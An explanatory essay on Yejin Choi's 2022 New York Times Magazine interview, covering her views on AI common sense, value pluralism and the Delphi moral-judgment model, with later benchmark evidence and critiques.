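# Yejin Choi's 2022 New York Times interview on common sense, values and the risks of AI

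## The interview and its background

In December 2022 The New York Times Magazine published David Marchese's *An A.I. Pioneer on What We Should Really Fear*, an interview with the computer scientist Yejin Choi. Choi worked on giving computers common sense and some grasp of human values, and thought that the AI systems of the time had little of either. In the interview she argues that people overrate these systems because they judge them by their best performances, and that AI should respect the diversity of human values instead of imposing one moral framework. She also thinks there is too much fear of AI and too much hype about it. The interview appeared three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this technology to a mass public, so it records a leading researcher's views at the very start of the boom that followed.

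The interview appeared in Talk, the magazine's interview column, which Marchese wrote. The page and the entry in AI2's *News Articles*, the press list of the Allen Institute for AI, give the date as December 21, 2022, but the web address contains December 26. Gary Marcus (2022) wrote in *An epic AI Debate*, in the last week of the year, that the magazine had profiled Choi "earlier this week", which fits the later date. The difference does not affect the arguments. The editing matters more, since the text was "edited and condensed from two conversations", according to its closing note. The magazine does not date the conversations, so one or both may have taken place before ChatGPT came out. Cuts may also explain places where Choi jumps from one thought to the next or leaves out an expected qualification.

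### Choi in 2022

Choi was 45 and held a chair in computer science at the University of Washington, with a joint appointment at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. In October 2022 the MacArthur Foundation made her one of that year's 25 fellows. The fellowship, which the press often calls a "genius grant", pays $800,000 over five years with no conditions attached, according to Gizmodo's *Interview With a Genius* (2022). The profile the foundation published with the award, *Yejin Choi*, says that she had studied at Seoul National University, taken a doctorate at Cornell in 2010 and taught at Stony Brook until 2014.

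Her field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI in which computers analyze and produce human language. Some of her earlier work had practical aims, such as a method for spotting fake consumer reviews. Another project used time-stamped, captioned photo albums to build a model that could infer the usual order of events in situations such as a restaurant visit. More recently she and her colleagues had built ATOMIC, a large store of everyday causes and effects, and COMET, which draws on it to generate several plausible inferences about a situation instead of one answer. The MacArthur Foundation reports that human evaluators found over 75 percent of COMET's inferences plausible. By the time of the award, the team was working on a similar system for ethical judgments.

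Choi was trying to build the two things she finds missing from AI in the interview, which gave her both close knowledge of the failures and a stake in the diagnosis. She had needed to defend the work before. She told Gizmodo that common sense had been a taboo subject in AI for decades, and that other researchers thought her naive when she took it up. Her views were settled by December. In October she had compared neural networks to "a parrot or mouth without a brain", and in November she told Crosscut (2022) that "there's no sentience or understanding" in computers that appear creative.

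### Language models, the Turing test and AGI

The magazine added numbered notes on seven points in the conversation, including GPT-3, the Turing test and AGI. A reader new to the field needs to understand all three, and first needs to know what a language model is.

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text, which can then write text of its own. During training, it is given passages from a very large collection of writing, each cut off partway, such as "The horse closed both its", and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. (Strictly speaking, it works with fragments of words, called tokens.) If the program gave the actual next word the probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* approaches 0. The training procedure adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the penalty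 a little smaller, then moves on to the next passage. Nobody has to label the passages, because the correct next word is already in the text.

The average penalty is lowest when the program's probabilities match how often each word follows in the text. Nearly all the probability should go to "eyes" after "The horse closed both its", but it should spread over doors, windows, letters and much else after "She opened the". The program therefore learns a range of reasonable continuations and a weight for each. Choi later uses this in the interview as an analogy for moral judgment. The program writes by picking a word according to its probabilities, adding it to the passage and predicting again.

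GPT-3, the system Choi talks about throughout, is a language model that OpenAI researchers presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model. At that size, it could attempt a task from a text description and a few worked examples, with no change to its parameters. Sometimes it came close to the best systems trained specially for the task. Human evaluators also had difficulty telling its news articles from those written by people. However, the researchers identified datasets on which it still struggled. Choi calls herself "a big fan of GPT-3" but adds that some people "make it bigger than it is".

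OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT by taking a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which was newer than GPT-3, and training it further for conversation. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant. They also ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model to score replies, then adjusted the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. Next-word prediction therefore only partly explains how ChatGPT came to answer as it does, although it describes the GPT-3 of 2020 well.

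The interview doesn't directly show whether Choi would have judged ChatGPT differently, since it never mentions that system. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, appears only in a joke about a future magazine editor. Some of her complaints clearly applied to ChatGPT too. At the launch, OpenAI itself warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and noted that ChatGPT could claim not to know something and then answer correctly after a slight change of wording. But an argument about average performance depends on how often this happened compared with GPT-3, which the warnings don't establish.

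The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think, whose terms he found too unclear. In the usual modern version, an evaluator judges a written conversation between a human and a machine and tries to identify the machine. The machine passes if the evaluator cannot reliably tell the two apart, so one convincing conversation is not enough. Answers count only for how closely they resemble a person's, whether or not they are correct. Choi disputes whether GPT-3 had passed.

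Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, not only narrow ones such as chess or translation. This is a stricter standard than the Turing test, because a program might talk like a person and still be unable to do much of what people do. Researchers have never agreed on a precise definition. People who disagree about whether AGI is near may therefore have different thresholds in mind, and Choi does not specify hers.

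### The order of the conversation

Marchese begins by asking about misconceptions about AI, and Choi answers that people generalize too hastily from a program's successes. They then discuss sentience, the capacity to feel, which had been in the news that year after a Google engineer claimed to have found it in an AI system. Choi is "skeptical" that humans will ever create a sentient AI, but says she might change her mind. They move on to common sense, which she compares to the dark matter of the universe, and then to GPT-3, the Turing test and AGI. She sees no reason to think AGI is close. Marchese asks what excites her most in her work, and she names value pluralism, by which she means the view that human values are many and differ between people and contexts. This leads to a long discussion of morality: how a machine could learn rules that nearly all have exceptions, whose values it would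 learn, and whether people should let machines make moral decisions at all. Here Choi discusses Delphi, an experimental question-and-answer model of moral judgment that her group released in 2021. Marchese then raises Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paper clips and destroys everything else in doing so. The conversation ends with humor, as Choi says that even the most advanced AI could not make sense of New Yorker cartoon captions and that the researchers sometimes couldn't either.

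### The headline and the text

Marchese never asks Choi what people should really fear, though the headline suggests that she will explain it. The word "fear" appears in the headline and the introduction, but not in the questions and answers. Unlike the headline, the introduction plays down people's fears. Marchese mentions the nightmare of "human displacement and obsolescence" but then writes, citing Choi as the authority, that "our gravest concerns should probably be tempered".

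The display text adds to the confusion. Below the headline, The New York Times (2022) placed Choi's remark about people who "naïvely think" that one extra rule against killing would make a paper-clip machine safe. On its own, the remark sounds like a warning about runaway AI. In the interview, Choi was asked whether the paper-clip example is concerning, and the remark is part of an answer that begins with "No".

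Choi does not list the dangers of AI or say which she thinks is worst. She mentions her worries while answering questions about other things. She gives examples of harmful things an AI might say, including to children, while defending Delphi against a misunderstanding. She admits that some private interest "inevitably" tips the ethical scale in reply to a question about hopes. Marchese brings up job losses in the introduction, but the interview itself addresses them only in the joke about the magazine editor. Any account of what Choi feared in 2022 therefore has to be pieced together from scattered remarks.

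The headline can be reconciled with the interview if it means that people should fear AI that is too stupid for the job they give it, rather than AI that is too clever for them to control. Several of Choi's answers fit that interpretation, but she never offers it as a summary of her position.

### Reception

Readers appreciated the interview and argued very little about it. Choi's colleague Noah Smith (2023) assigned it for the first lecture of his University of Washington course, *Natural Language Processing (CSE 517)*, on January 3, alongside the opening chapter of a textbook, and kept a copy among the course documents. Smith told the students that researchers in the field had long been obsessed with the news, and that "Today, the news is obsessed with NLP." He wanted to teach them to draw "the right inferences" from such coverage. Smith does not assess Choi's claims in his slides, and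 because the two taught in the same department, the assignment is weak evidence of any wider influence.

Elsewhere, writers mainly linked to the interview. Stephen Downes, who writes about online education, pointed to an archived copy dated December 30. Chris Bigum (2022), in *Bibs & bobs #13*, found it through Downes, called it "a seriously useful read" and copied out the passages on common sense and value pluralism without discussing them. The philosophy site Daily Nous, in a *Mini-Heap* of links, highlighted Choi's suggestion that a machine could learn moral decision-making the way it learns which word comes next. Nobody commented under the post, although philosophers would probably have objections to that suggestion.

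*An Intelligible Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a post on the conservation blog Organikos, explains that its writer had seen AI appear more and more "as a source of fear" and had stopped reading articles about it, but made an exception for this interview. At least one reader came to the interview for relief from fear, despite its headline.

None of these writers disputes anything Choi said or offers new evidence for it. The objections to her arguments come from people who worked on the same questions but did not reply to the interview.

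One contemporary indication of how Choi's views compared with those of other experts comes from the AGI Debate on December 23, which Marcus co-organized. Choi gave two talks there, one on common sense and one on value pluralism and ethical reasoning. According to Marcus, none of the speakers thought that current AI was anything like AGI, although Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia thought AGI might arrive by 2030. Choi's doubts about AGI were therefore common among the speakers, but they were not a representative sample of the field, since Marcus was a well-known critic of the prevailing approach to AI and most of the speakers shared at least some of his dissatisfaction.

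## What Choi meant by common sense, and whether AI has it

Choi told Marchese that common sense is "the dark matter of intelligence". Visible matter makes up only about 5 percent of the universe. The rest is dark matter and dark energy, which nobody can see, but physicists accept that they exist because the visible part makes no sense without them. Choi uses "common sense" to mean the everyday knowledge that people share but rarely state, together with the ability to apply it to new cases. Her example is the number of eyes a horse has, which everybody knows but almost nobody has ever had a reason to mention.

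The comparison is limited because physicists can estimate how much of the universe is dark, while Choi admits that nobody knows what fraction of human knowledge goes unsaid. She calls it her "speculation" that there is a lot.

*The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi's 2022 essay in the journal Daedalus, uses a fuller example, a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two monsters in a tunnel. Computer vision systems could already identify the monsters and the tunnel. People also see a hostile monster chasing a frightened one, even though both have the same face. They infer this from background knowledge about chases, and would change their minds if they learned that the monsters were practicing a dance. Such a conclusion is defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable given the information so far but new information can overturn it.

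Choi makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that people leave much of their shared knowledge unsaid, which suggests that a program learning only from text might never come across it. The second is that people can think of exceptions to a rule without having been taught those exceptions.

The claim about unsaid knowledge is a weaker argument against language models than it looks, because a text can imply a fact without stating it. For example, "The horse closed both its eyes" implies that a horse has two eyes, though nobody would write the sentence to tell readers that. A model trained to predict the next word in millions of such sentences can learn a good deal that their writers never meant to teach. The claim about exceptions is harder to answer.

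### Why a list of exceptions never closes

Birds can fly, but penguins generally cannot. According to Choi, AI researchers once thought they could simply write this into a program as a rule with an exception. The programmer would have to add ostriches and kiwis, but the list of flightless species is finite. Choi points out that newborn birds, injured birds, birds covered in oil and birds in a cage cannot fly either.

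These are circumstances that can affect any bird, rather than species, and there is no complete list of them to copy from. The exceptions also have exceptions, since a bird with an injured toe can still fly, and so can a bird in a cage the size of a concert hall. A programmer who settled for 20 yes-or-no conditions would face over a million combinations (2 to the power of 20), and each further condition would double the number. People manage without such a list. As Choi says of the exceptions, "you and I can think of them even though nobody told us".

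Choi argues in the essay that writing "birds usually fly" and attaching a probability does not address the problem. A probability can represent uncertainty only about conditions the programmer has thought of. If the program has no variable for oil, it will give the oiled bird the same chance of flying as any other. She argues that formal logic assumes someone will supply all the variables and rules in advance, and nobody has found a way to do that at the scale of everyday life.

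Choi instead proposed expressing everyday knowledge in ordinary language and having a neural network generate inferences as needed. Her group built ATOMIC, a knowledge graph of everyday causes and effects that held more than 1.3 million rules and facts by the time of the essay. It links short statements through relations such as what a person probably wanted or needed to do beforehand. The group used ATOMIC to train COMET, a neural model that takes in a sentence about an event and generates likely causes, effects and intentions. Given "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches", COMET generates "to start a fire" as what Gary wants and "to get a lighter" as what he first needed to do. ATOMIC contains nothing about stacking kindling, so COMET had generalized beyond it.

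Choi counts both answers as correct, though the lighter is a little odd. Someone who wants to start a fire usually needs one, but Gary already has matches. COMET's answer is a small example of the difficulty with the birds. The human evaluators who found most of COMET's inferences plausible also used a fairly forgiving standard, since an inference can be plausible in general and still wrong in a particular case.

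Choi's essay also describes a project on what the researchers call symbolic knowledge distillation, in which they had GPT-3 write a collection of everyday rules and facts like ATOMIC. The machine-written collection could exceed the human-written one in scale, quality and diversity. GPT-3 had learned from text, so much of what people supposedly never say must have been recoverable from what they write.

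*Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), which Choi co-wrote, deals directly with exceptions to generics, which are general statements such as "birds can fly" that people accept as true despite counterexamples. Its system takes a generic and produces cases where it holds ("owls can fly") and cases where it fails ("penguins can't fly"). The system first collects subtypes of the generic's subject, such as kinds of bird, partly from an existing knowledge base and partly from GPT-3. It then starts a sentence such as "Penguins can't" and has GPT-2, an older language model, finish it using some form of "fly". Finally, filters trained on human judgments remove statements that are false, vague or irrelevant.

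From about 650 generics, the system produced 12,562 confirming cases and 6,297 exceptions. In a human evaluation, its precision, the share of its statements that were right, was 12.8 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3 given a few examples. This is decent evidence that GPT-3 handled exceptions poorly in 2022. But precision doesn't measure how many exceptions the system missed, and missing exceptions are the problem with a written list.

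### Hasty generalization and the best performance

Choi thinks one impressive performance is poor evidence of a machine's other abilities, because "what's easy for machines can be hard for humans and vice versa". The "hasty generalizations" she describes to Marchese are understandable, since the same inference usually works for people, whose abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can translate a novel, for example, can surely say how many eyes a horse has.

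If she is right, a silly mistake about horses would also be poor evidence about a machine's mathematical ability, though she doesn't mention this. Someone who concludes from a collection of embarrassing errors that a system is useless is generalizing as hastily as the enthusiasts who assume that a machine capable of a brilliant proof also knows about horses.

Choi also objects to how people choose their evidence. Some said that GPT-3 had passed the Turing test. She replies that it may look that way "based on one best performance", but that the average was far from "robust human intelligence". When somebody picks the best result, she says, "that's actually human intelligence doing the hard work of selection".

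Anyone who sees only selected answers can't tell a weak model from a strong one. Suppose a model gives a good answer 30% of the time and its attempts are independent. The chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so a person who asks ten times and keeps the best answer will have a good one 97% of the time. The same model would get five answers in a row right about once in 400 tries. Even a model that is right 95% of the time gets five in a row right only 77% of the time (0.95^5).

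In practice, a model's attempts are seldom fully independent. A model that always fails on the same questions does no better when asked again, so its best and average performance on any one question are the same. Choi's objection also depends on a person selecting the best answer. If a program can check the answers, as it can with a formal mathematical proof, the machine can generate a thousand attempts and discard the bad ones itself, so it can fairly be credited with the best one. Conversation has no such checker, and the evaluator in a Turing test reads every reply, so Choi is right that the average matters there.

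### The New Yorker captions

Choi gives Marchese no figures for average performance, but a study she mentions at the end of the interview includes some. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022), which Choi co-wrote, tests AI models using 14 years of The New Yorker's weekly cartoon caption contest. The models had three tasks: choosing the caption that belongs to a cartoon from five candidates, telling a finalist from a caption that didn't make the final, and explaining the joke. Some models received the cartoon itself, while others received a written description and so didn't have to interpret the image.

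| Model or group | What it was given | Correct captions chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 20% |
| Best image model (CLIP) | cartoon | 62% |
| GPT-3, five examples | description | 57% |
| GPT-3, further trained on the task | description | 75% |
| GPT-4, five examples | description | 84.5% |
| People | cartoon | 94% |

The GPT-4 result comes from a version dated May 2023, which Hessel and colleagues added after the interview. Given the same number of worked examples, GPT-4 scored 27 points higher than the earlier model. Judges still preferred the human explanation of a joke to GPT-4's in more than two-thirds of cases.

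The human scores come from only three people, two of whom helped write the study. Spotting the finalist is also a doubtful test of understanding, because on captions chosen by the magazine's editors, a model that never saw the cartoon or a description of it did about as well as people (64.5% against 64.6%). The matching and explanation results better support Choi's remark that "even the fanciest AI today" could not decipher the captions, though they are now dated, since they describe models from 2022 and 2023.

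### Everyday questions in text

By 2026 the best models answered everyday questions in text better than people. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible completions. In one, a glass is on a table, Ali bumps it, and the reader must choose whether it breaks. People chose correctly 71% of the time, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. Many smaller models did no better than people.

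The study also fits poorly with Choi's picture of human common sense, because people did worse when the usual outcome failed to occur. They were right 92% of the time when a change of state was to be expected, but 79% of the time when a small alteration to the scenario meant the change would not happen. In one scenario, coffee stands on a table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly said colder. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% said colder.

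In a second group, people who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later in the session, and some defended their answers, so carelessness doesn't explain these errors. A score below 1% on a question where guessing would give 50% suggests that people were answering a different question. Stew belongs on a stove, so someone who turns on a stove with stew nearby is probably heating the stew. Choi means this kind of filling in what the text leaves out when she talks about common sense, and here the scoring penalized it.

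Even so, thinking of exceptions when asked is evidently easier than noticing that one applies. The people Choi calls "you and I" can list birds that can't fly when they have time to think, but they may still miss the pot on the table.

Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off components inside some of the models. The models' answers diverged from people's far more when the components removed were ones that responded to the particular things in a scenario, such as a painting or a mountain, than when they were ones that responded to the abstract relation, such as "north of". The researchers conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. If so, the common complaint that a model is merely matching patterns doesn't distinguish it from a person. The researchers could not inspect the most accurate models, so it is unknown how those avoid the mistakes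 people make.

### Reliability

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines the average case, as Choi asked people to do, and also goes beyond it. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Average-case performance was very high among the best models, with the top five of 18 answering 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

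The questions come in families of four close variants. When Kelly and colleagues counted only consistent success, across repeated attempts and across the variants, the average for the same five models dropped to 86%. All five had a perfect score when one success within a family was enough, so they could solve every kind of problem in the exam but did not always do so. Among all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points, so the reliability of the leading models does not show how reliable smaller, faster ones are.

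These percentages make the models look worse than they would on everyday questions in general. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four attempts, and they also wanted failures that would seem absurd. They set a lower standard for people, requiring only that a majority could complete each task. The exam is good evidence that models still make strange mistakes, but it doesn't reliably show how often a user will encounter one.

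It still supports Choi's point about hasty generalization. Kelly and colleagues list these lapses alongside AI-assisted progress on the famously hard Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean. Nobody could have inferred from those results that the models would always count the mugs correctly.

### Seeing and knowing

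It is less clear whether the exam shows a lack of common sense. Only 16 of the 544 questions are classed as commonsense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the wrong answers and miscounted objects 23%. Many visual errors were to be expected, because 316 of the questions (58%) include an image, but visual errors made up a larger share of the wrong answers than that. More reasoning time also helped the models much less with images than with text.

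*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) isolated this weakness with 85 puzzles that a person solves by looking back and forth across a picture, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the scraps of fabric that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from the lowest setting to the highest multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold and added only about 8 points. The best system that could write and run its own image-processing code solved 50.6%.

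It is hard to see what unspoken knowledge would have helped. Everyone knows what a rope is, but that doesn't tell them where this one goes. By Choi's definition, most of these errors are failures of visual perception rather than common sense. Zhang and colleagues describe a typical error in which the model answers from learned expectations instead of measuring what is in the picture. Such a model could answer that a horse has two eyes when the drawing shows three.

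A defender of Choi could reply that she also spoke more loosely of "all the easy stuff", and that people find following a rope easy. On that reading, the visual failures do count as evidence that machine abilities are uneven. Those abilities are uneven within vision too. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested 21 visual abilities. Before GPT-6 Astra joined the comparison, 16% of the items were too hard for all eight models, and counting was by far the worst area. GPT-6 Astra then came first outright in 11 abilities but trailed another model on color perception.

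Models do better than people on some spatial judgments. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations such as which object is closer, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions about whether objects lie within a certain distance, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the margins are rough.

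The work from 2026 that comes closest to Shepard's monsters is *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test of intuitive inference from images and video. Its researchers sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models according to cause. Perception accounted for 53% and abstract reasoning for only 5%. The other 41% were failures of latent inference, where the model had to work out something the picture implied without showing it, such as a person's intent. These figures are shares of the failures and don't show how often the models failed. But a model that can see the figures in a scene and misses what one of them is about to do has the gap Choi described in 2022. On tasks that defeated five or more models, a median of 80% failed for the same reason, so asking a different model would often not have helped.

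## Value pluralism and the attempt to teach it to AI

Choi described value pluralism to Marchese as "the fact that value is not singular". She also said "there's no universal truth", and admitted that this makes a lot of people uncomfortable. She concluded that AI should learn "uncertainty and distribution of opinions". A distribution of opinions is the share of a population that holds each answer to a question, rather than the majority answer alone.

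### Exceptions, contexts, hard cases and disagreements

Choi's examples are less alike than she suggests. The flightless birds are exceptions to a generalization and don't involve values. Whether a bird can fly has a definite answer once someone says which bird it is and what has happened to it.

Choi's example of whether it is OK to leave a closet door open is mostly about context. Choi says a tidy person might always close the door, while she might leave it open. But she would close it if the closet were temperature-controlled, and in someone else's house she would "probably behave". Two people could agree about all of these situations and still answer the general question differently because they picture different closets.

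Mercy killing is a harder case. Choi gives "Don't kill people" as an example of a moral truth, then asks what happens to it in a mercy killing. More detail may not settle the matter, because one person can still both believe that killing is wrong and want to end someone's suffering. Choi's remark that AI should understand that "half the country thinks otherwise" concerns a different conflict, between people who have made up their minds and disagree.

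A sensible adviser would ask which closet it was, explain the arguments for and against the mercy killing, and mention that the country is divided. Of these three responses, only the last clearly requires a distribution of opinions.

In philosophy, value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which do not all reduce to one, such as happiness. Isaiah Berlin, its best-known modern defender, argued that genuine values such as liberty and equality can conflict, so that choosing one may mean a real loss of another, even if everybody agrees on the choice. Berlin denied that he was a relativist, someone who thinks moral judgments are true only relative to a culture or an outlook. A pluralist can hold that cruelty is wrong everywhere. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on value pluralism also distinguishes the view from political pluralism, which concerns how a state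 should treat citizens whose values differ.

Choi says that "there must be some moral truth, you know?" soon after a remark that sounds like relativism: "There's no universal truth." Of her examples, Berlin would most readily recognize mercy killing as value pluralism. Her request that AI respect the diversity of people's values, instead of "enforcing some normalized moral framework onto everybody", is closer to political pluralism, since even someone who believes that every moral question has one right answer could support it.

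### Ten people and a closet door

Choi based her proposal on how a language model learns. She said there is rarely one correct next word, yet the model learns "the distribution of the reasonable words that could come next". She thought "moral decision-making can be done like that as well".

Suppose ten people say whether it is OK to leave a closet door open. Six say it's fine, three say it depends and one says no. A model gives these answers the probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*, which add up to 1. The penalty for each person is the same as in next-word prediction: −log of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. The average over the ten people, called the cross-entropy loss, is

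L = −(0.6 log *a* + 0.3 log *b* + 0.1 log *c*).

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Any other choice adds

0.6 log(0.6/*a*) + 0.3 log(0.3/*b*) + 0.1 log(0.1/*c*).

This extra loss is never negative. Inverting the fractions inside the logarithms reverses the sign of the sum. Since log *x* is at most *x* − 1 for any positive number *x*, the reversed sum is at most (*a* − 0.6) + (*b* − 0.3) + (*c* − 0.1), which is zero because both sets of numbers add up to 1. The extra loss is zero only if the model matches the ten people exactly.

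If the people preparing the data keep only the majority answer, "fine", the loss is just −log *a*, and the model does best by putting all its probability there. With natural logarithms, the two kinds of training compare as follows:

| Model's probabilities (fine, depends, no) | Loss on all ten answers | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
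| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.02 |

The overconfident model thus scores well against majority labels but worst against the full set of answers. Majority labels also make this question look identical to one on which all ten people said "fine".

Even a perfect match can mislead, because a distribution of answers doesn't show why the answers differ. The three who said "it depends" may agree with everyone else about any particular closet, and all ten might have said no if the question had mentioned temperature control. In that case, the answers vary because the question is vague, and a more specific question would fix that. Similarly, ten people who are each torn over a mercy killing and split five to five produce the same distribution as five firm supporters and five firm opponents.

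### How Delphi worked

Choi's group released Delphi in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that they started with an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model that already had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations.

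The judgments came from existing datasets labeled by crowd workers, who are paid online for small tasks. About 87% of the items came from Social Chemistry, whose crowd workers wrote rules of thumb about situations taken from Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. One such rule is that running the blender at 5am is rude. The team turned Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules into many more items by adding context, rephrasing them as questions and reversing the judgments, so the Norm Bank contains far fewer separate human opinions than items.

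Users typed in a situation, a question or a statement. Delphi classified a situation as good, bad or discretionary, meaning up to the individual, and added a short phrase such as "it's rude". To the statement "women cannot be scientists" it replied "no, women can". It could often adjust to context, as the closet door example requires. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. It called throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude.

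On 1,000 unseen items from the Norm Bank, Delphi's answers were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The gap is partly due to GPT-3 having no worked examples in that test. With some, GPT-3 reached 82.8%, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any, according to *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in Nature Machine Intelligence. Delphi also had a large advantage in predicting what these particular crowd workers would say, because it had trained on over a million items of the same kind as the test.

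The score also doesn't measure whether Delphi learned a distribution of opinions. Three crowd workers judged each answer and the majority verdict stood, so an answer that one of the three found implausible counted as fully correct. Relying on agreement with people is common. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models, and found that the tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments in carefully chosen scenarios.

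The choice of scenarios also matters. One source, which supplied only about 1% of the Norm Bank's items, deliberately left out divisive cases and gave mercy killing as an example. Choi would later recommend a distribution for this kind of case.

### The public demo

Anyone could ask Delphi questions on a website, and by 2022 the public had sent more than four million. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors soon found they could get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it. Delphi also rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

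Jiang and colleagues also list failures by Delphi. It rated performing genocide as wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs". It rated practicing the drums as okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm, and torturing a cat as okay if others didn't see it. Hardly anyone holds these opinions, so they can't reflect what the crowd workers thought. Delphi had apparently learned to associate phrases like "creates jobs" with approval, and gave them more weight than the act itself.

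In the interview, Choi calls it a "misunderstanding" that Delphi was meant to take over moral decisions from people. She says it was a first step in testing what AI could do and "not for people to take moral advice from", and that the team thought it had made this clear. According to Carnegie Council, a disclaimer appeared on the website within days of its launch, and shortly after that users had to accept terms before asking anything. The warning was therefore in place for most of the time Delphi was public, but some of the first visitors may not have seen it.

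### Description or prescription

The most detailed critique came within weeks, in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that Delphi could not be purely descriptive, although its makers said it was. A dataset can describe what people think, but a machine that answers "it's wrong" when given a new situation is making a moral judgment and treating the average opinion as correct. The average of hundreds of guesses at an ox's weight can come very close because the ox has a weight, but Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality the same way. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which the majority holds in some parts of Europe and which a model trained on local opinion could learn.

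They also object that nobody can argue with Delphi's verdicts. Moral views change through debate and dissent, as they did over slavery, but no particular person stands behind what Delphi outputs. The crowd workers have no control over how the model uses their judgments, and the model can't be held accountable.

In a 2022 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that it is possible to describe moral beliefs without endorsing them. The World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981, and nobody thinks its purpose is to tell people what to believe. They also reject the claim that conflicting judgments are useless as a basis for a consistent ethics, since moral philosophers routinely start with conflicting intuitions and work toward consistent principles.

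The second reply is convincing as a point about philosophy, although the team concedes that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in the way these philosophers require. The comparison with a survey is weaker. A survey shows that, for example, 60% of respondents in some country gave a certain answer, whereas Delphi's output was just "it's rude", with no indication of who thought so or how many disagreed. Choi's proposal in the interview would meet this objection better than her group's paper does, because a model that gave the share of people behind each answer would work like a survey. Talat and colleagues accept that a good model might reproduce the results of polling the population behind its data, but they deny that it could be expected to do more.

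As an alternative, they suggest modeling AI safety on seat belts, which protect people without any understanding of ethics. Choi argues in the interview that AI has to understand human values broadly, because knowing which keywords tend to go with racism isn't enough. There is modest evidence for this. After further training on only 100 examples of veiled hate speech, Delphi classified 71.0% of new cases correctly, compared with 67.1% for the T5 model it was built on. Moral training seems to have helped, but Delphi still got nearly three in ten cases wrong, which is too many for a dependable safeguard.

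### Whose opinions, and which ones to reject

Next-word prediction is an imperfect model for moral decisions because the two have different aims. If six writers in ten continue a sentence with "door", a language model should give "door" a probability of 0.6. But knowing that six people in ten approve of an action doesn't settle whether to do it. A machine that chose its moral decisions at random, as a language model chooses words, would act on the least popular view about the closet door one time in ten. Choi instead imagines a system that has a position and knows that many people disagree, but the distribution of opinions alone doesn't determine what that position should be.

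Someone must also decide whom to ask. If 90% of people in one country approve of something and 10% in another do, pooling equal numbers from both gives 50% approval, which is wrong for both countries. Delphi was trained mainly on the judgments of educated, white crowd workers in the United States. Its output described eating with the left hand in India as normal, though people there consider it unclean.

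Choi also acknowledged to Marchese that Delphi was "left-leaning" because many of its crowd workers were. She said it could annoy both sides, as it was not left enough for the left and possibly not inclusive enough for the right. She gave no figures, but Jiang and colleagues offer a little support. They tested Delphi on statements that combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Among political groups, Delphi failed to affirm a right about 1% of the time, and the two groups they name as targets of this bias are libertarians and Republicans. But "left-leaning" is a poor summary of Delphi's biases, because the failure rate was much higher, about 6%, for groups defined by wealth or class, with poor and homeless people worst affected.

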